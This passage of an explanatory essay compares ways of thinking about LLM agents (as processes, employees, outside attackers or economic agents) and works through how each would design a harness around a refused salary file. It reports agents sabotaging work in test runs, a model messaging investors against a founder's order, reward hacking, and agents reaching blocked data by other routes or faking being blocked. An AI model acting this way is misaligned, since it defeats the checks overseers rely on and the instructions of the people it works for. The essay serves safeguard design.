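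File permissions would not have caught this, because the agent had legitimate access to what it changed. Someone who compared the agent to a disgruntled employee might have kept a channel for objections open and required a detailed sign-off. But every run used the same scenario, so the experiment doesn't show whether an open channel would have prevented the sabotage. The researchers were also searching for scenarios that produce failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test.

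The comparison can also change how people judge the same action. In another simulation, GPT-5.5 was working on a startup founder's laptop when it found signs of fraud. In one run it warned investors, although the founder had told it to stop. People who compare the model to an employee might call it a whistleblower, while those who compare it to a process would see a program that sent unauthorised messages.

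The employee comparison misleads most about punishment. Employees can lose their jobs, reputations or freedom, and most want to avoid that. An agent's run ends however it behaves, and nobody knows how to threaten it with something it reliably cares about. Companies can also start a thousand copies of an agent, which they can't do with an employee. Having one copy approve another's work is a poor substitute for review by a second person, because the same misleading text may fool both copies. But copying also lets a developer put the same agent through thousands of trial days before giving it real access.

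*From tools to thieves* (2025), which collected the public's metaphors for AI, warns that warm and human-like metaphors may lead people to trust AI more than they should. "New colleague" sounds like one of those metaphors.

### The outside attacker

An outside attacker trying to break in usually starts with no legitimate access and incomplete knowledge, probes for weaknesses, and changes approach when something fails. Defenders respond with measures that don't rely on the attacker's cooperation, such as reducing what an outsider can reach, fixing known flaws, limiting repeated attempts, watching for unusual activity and hiring testers to attack first.

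This comparison describes an agent's persistence better than the process does. The worst-case argument for sandboxes already treats the agent this way.

Unlike an attacker, an agent is given access by an owner who wants it to succeed, and it needs some access to be useful. Its attempts to get past a limit may come from a forgotten instruction or a wrongly set permission rather than hostility, and clearer instructions sometimes change what it does. Someone who thinks only of attackers would give up that simple safeguard. They might also focus on break-ins and overlook an agent that does its assigned job badly with legitimate access.

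### The agent in economics

In economics, an agent is anyone who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. A manager, for example, runs a firm for its owners. Principal-agent theory assumes that the agent has interests of its own, knows things the principal doesn't (such as how hard it worked), and chooses whatever serves those interests best. The principal can respond by tying pay to results, checking some of the work, or penalising misconduct.

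In the simplest version, a penalty $F$ deters misconduct that would gain the agent $g$ if the chance $p$ of detection is high enough:

$$pF > g$$

If cheating would gain a manager $1,000 and audits detect one case in ten, the penalty has to exceed $10,000 to deter cheating. An LLM agent has no money to lose, and other penalties may not affect its behavior either. If no penalty does, even frequent audits won't deter it, although they can still find the damage.

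A fine gives a person with settled preferences a reason to behave, whereas a penalty in training changes what the model tends to do, and the model may not choose by comparing payoffs at all. Principal-agent theory usually takes the agent's preferences as given, and the problem is what contract to offer. But developers partly create an LLM agent's preferences, without knowing exactly which ones they have created.

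The theory is most useful as a warning about rewards. A principal who rewards measurable results gets more of whatever the measure counts, including cheating that the measure fails to detect. Anthropic's experiment with training tasks in which cheating could earn a reward is an example.

### A refused file

Suppose a company asks its agent to prepare next year's budget. The agent needs the salary file, but the harness blocks access. Someone may have restricted the file deliberately or forgotten to add a permission.

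A designer who thinks of the agent as a process has the harness return an error and applies the same check to the shell and every other route to the file. The file stays closed, but nobody finds out whether the refusal was a mistake. A designer who thinks of the agent as an employee has the harness explain the refusal and forward a request to the file's owner, while the agent works on the rest of the budget. This could finish the job properly if the agent waits for an answer and the owner doesn't approve a persuasive request too quickly.

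With an attacker in mind, the designer tells the agent as little as possible and treats a second attempt by another route as an alarm. With principal-agent theory in mind, the designer goes back to training and makes an honest report of the problem worthwhile. Say a finished budget earns 1 point, an honest "I was blocked" earns $r$, and getting round the refusal earns the same 1 point unless an audit detects it, in which case it costs $k$. Reporting honestly pays better if

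$$r > (1-p) - pk$$

With a 10% chance of detection and no reward for honest reports, the penalty $k$ has to exceed 9 points. If an honest report earns 0.8 points, a penalty above 1 point is enough. But a high reward for reports also gives the agent a reason to claim it is blocked when it isn't. If it would finish a hard task 70% of the time, trying earns 0.7 points on average, less than the 0.8 for reporting a block. The harness can check whether it refused a request, though an agent might learn to provoke a refusal by deliberately asking for something off limits.

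| Comparison | What the agent learns from the refusal | What happens if it tries another route | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Access failed | The same check refuses it, if the check covers that route | A mistaken refusal goes unnoticed |
| Employee | The reason, and whom to ask | The file's owner questions it about the log | The owner may give in, or the agent may not wait |
| Outside attacker | As little as possible | The harness suspends the run and withdraws its access | Harmless runs stop over wrong settings |
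| Economic agent | In training, that an honest report earns credit | An audit may detect it, and training penalises it | Nothing blocks the action itself |

A company can combine most of these measures, but the employee and attacker designs conflict over how much to explain to the agent. The process comparison helps settle how much is safe. An explanation may point the agent to a route the check misses if the check is in only one tool, but if the check covers every route to the file, the explanation gives the agent little to exploit except the name of someone to persuade.

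They also conflict over the second attempt. Suspending the run at once would be harsh if the agent had forgotten the limit, so the harness could refuse an identical request again and suspend the run only if the agent tries another way to reach the same file. A check in the kernel can recognise the file whichever tool the agent uses, but not the salaries if the agent finds them in an old email it has permission to read. A manager would expect an employee to ask before using those figures, but a process that reads a permitted email has broken no rule.
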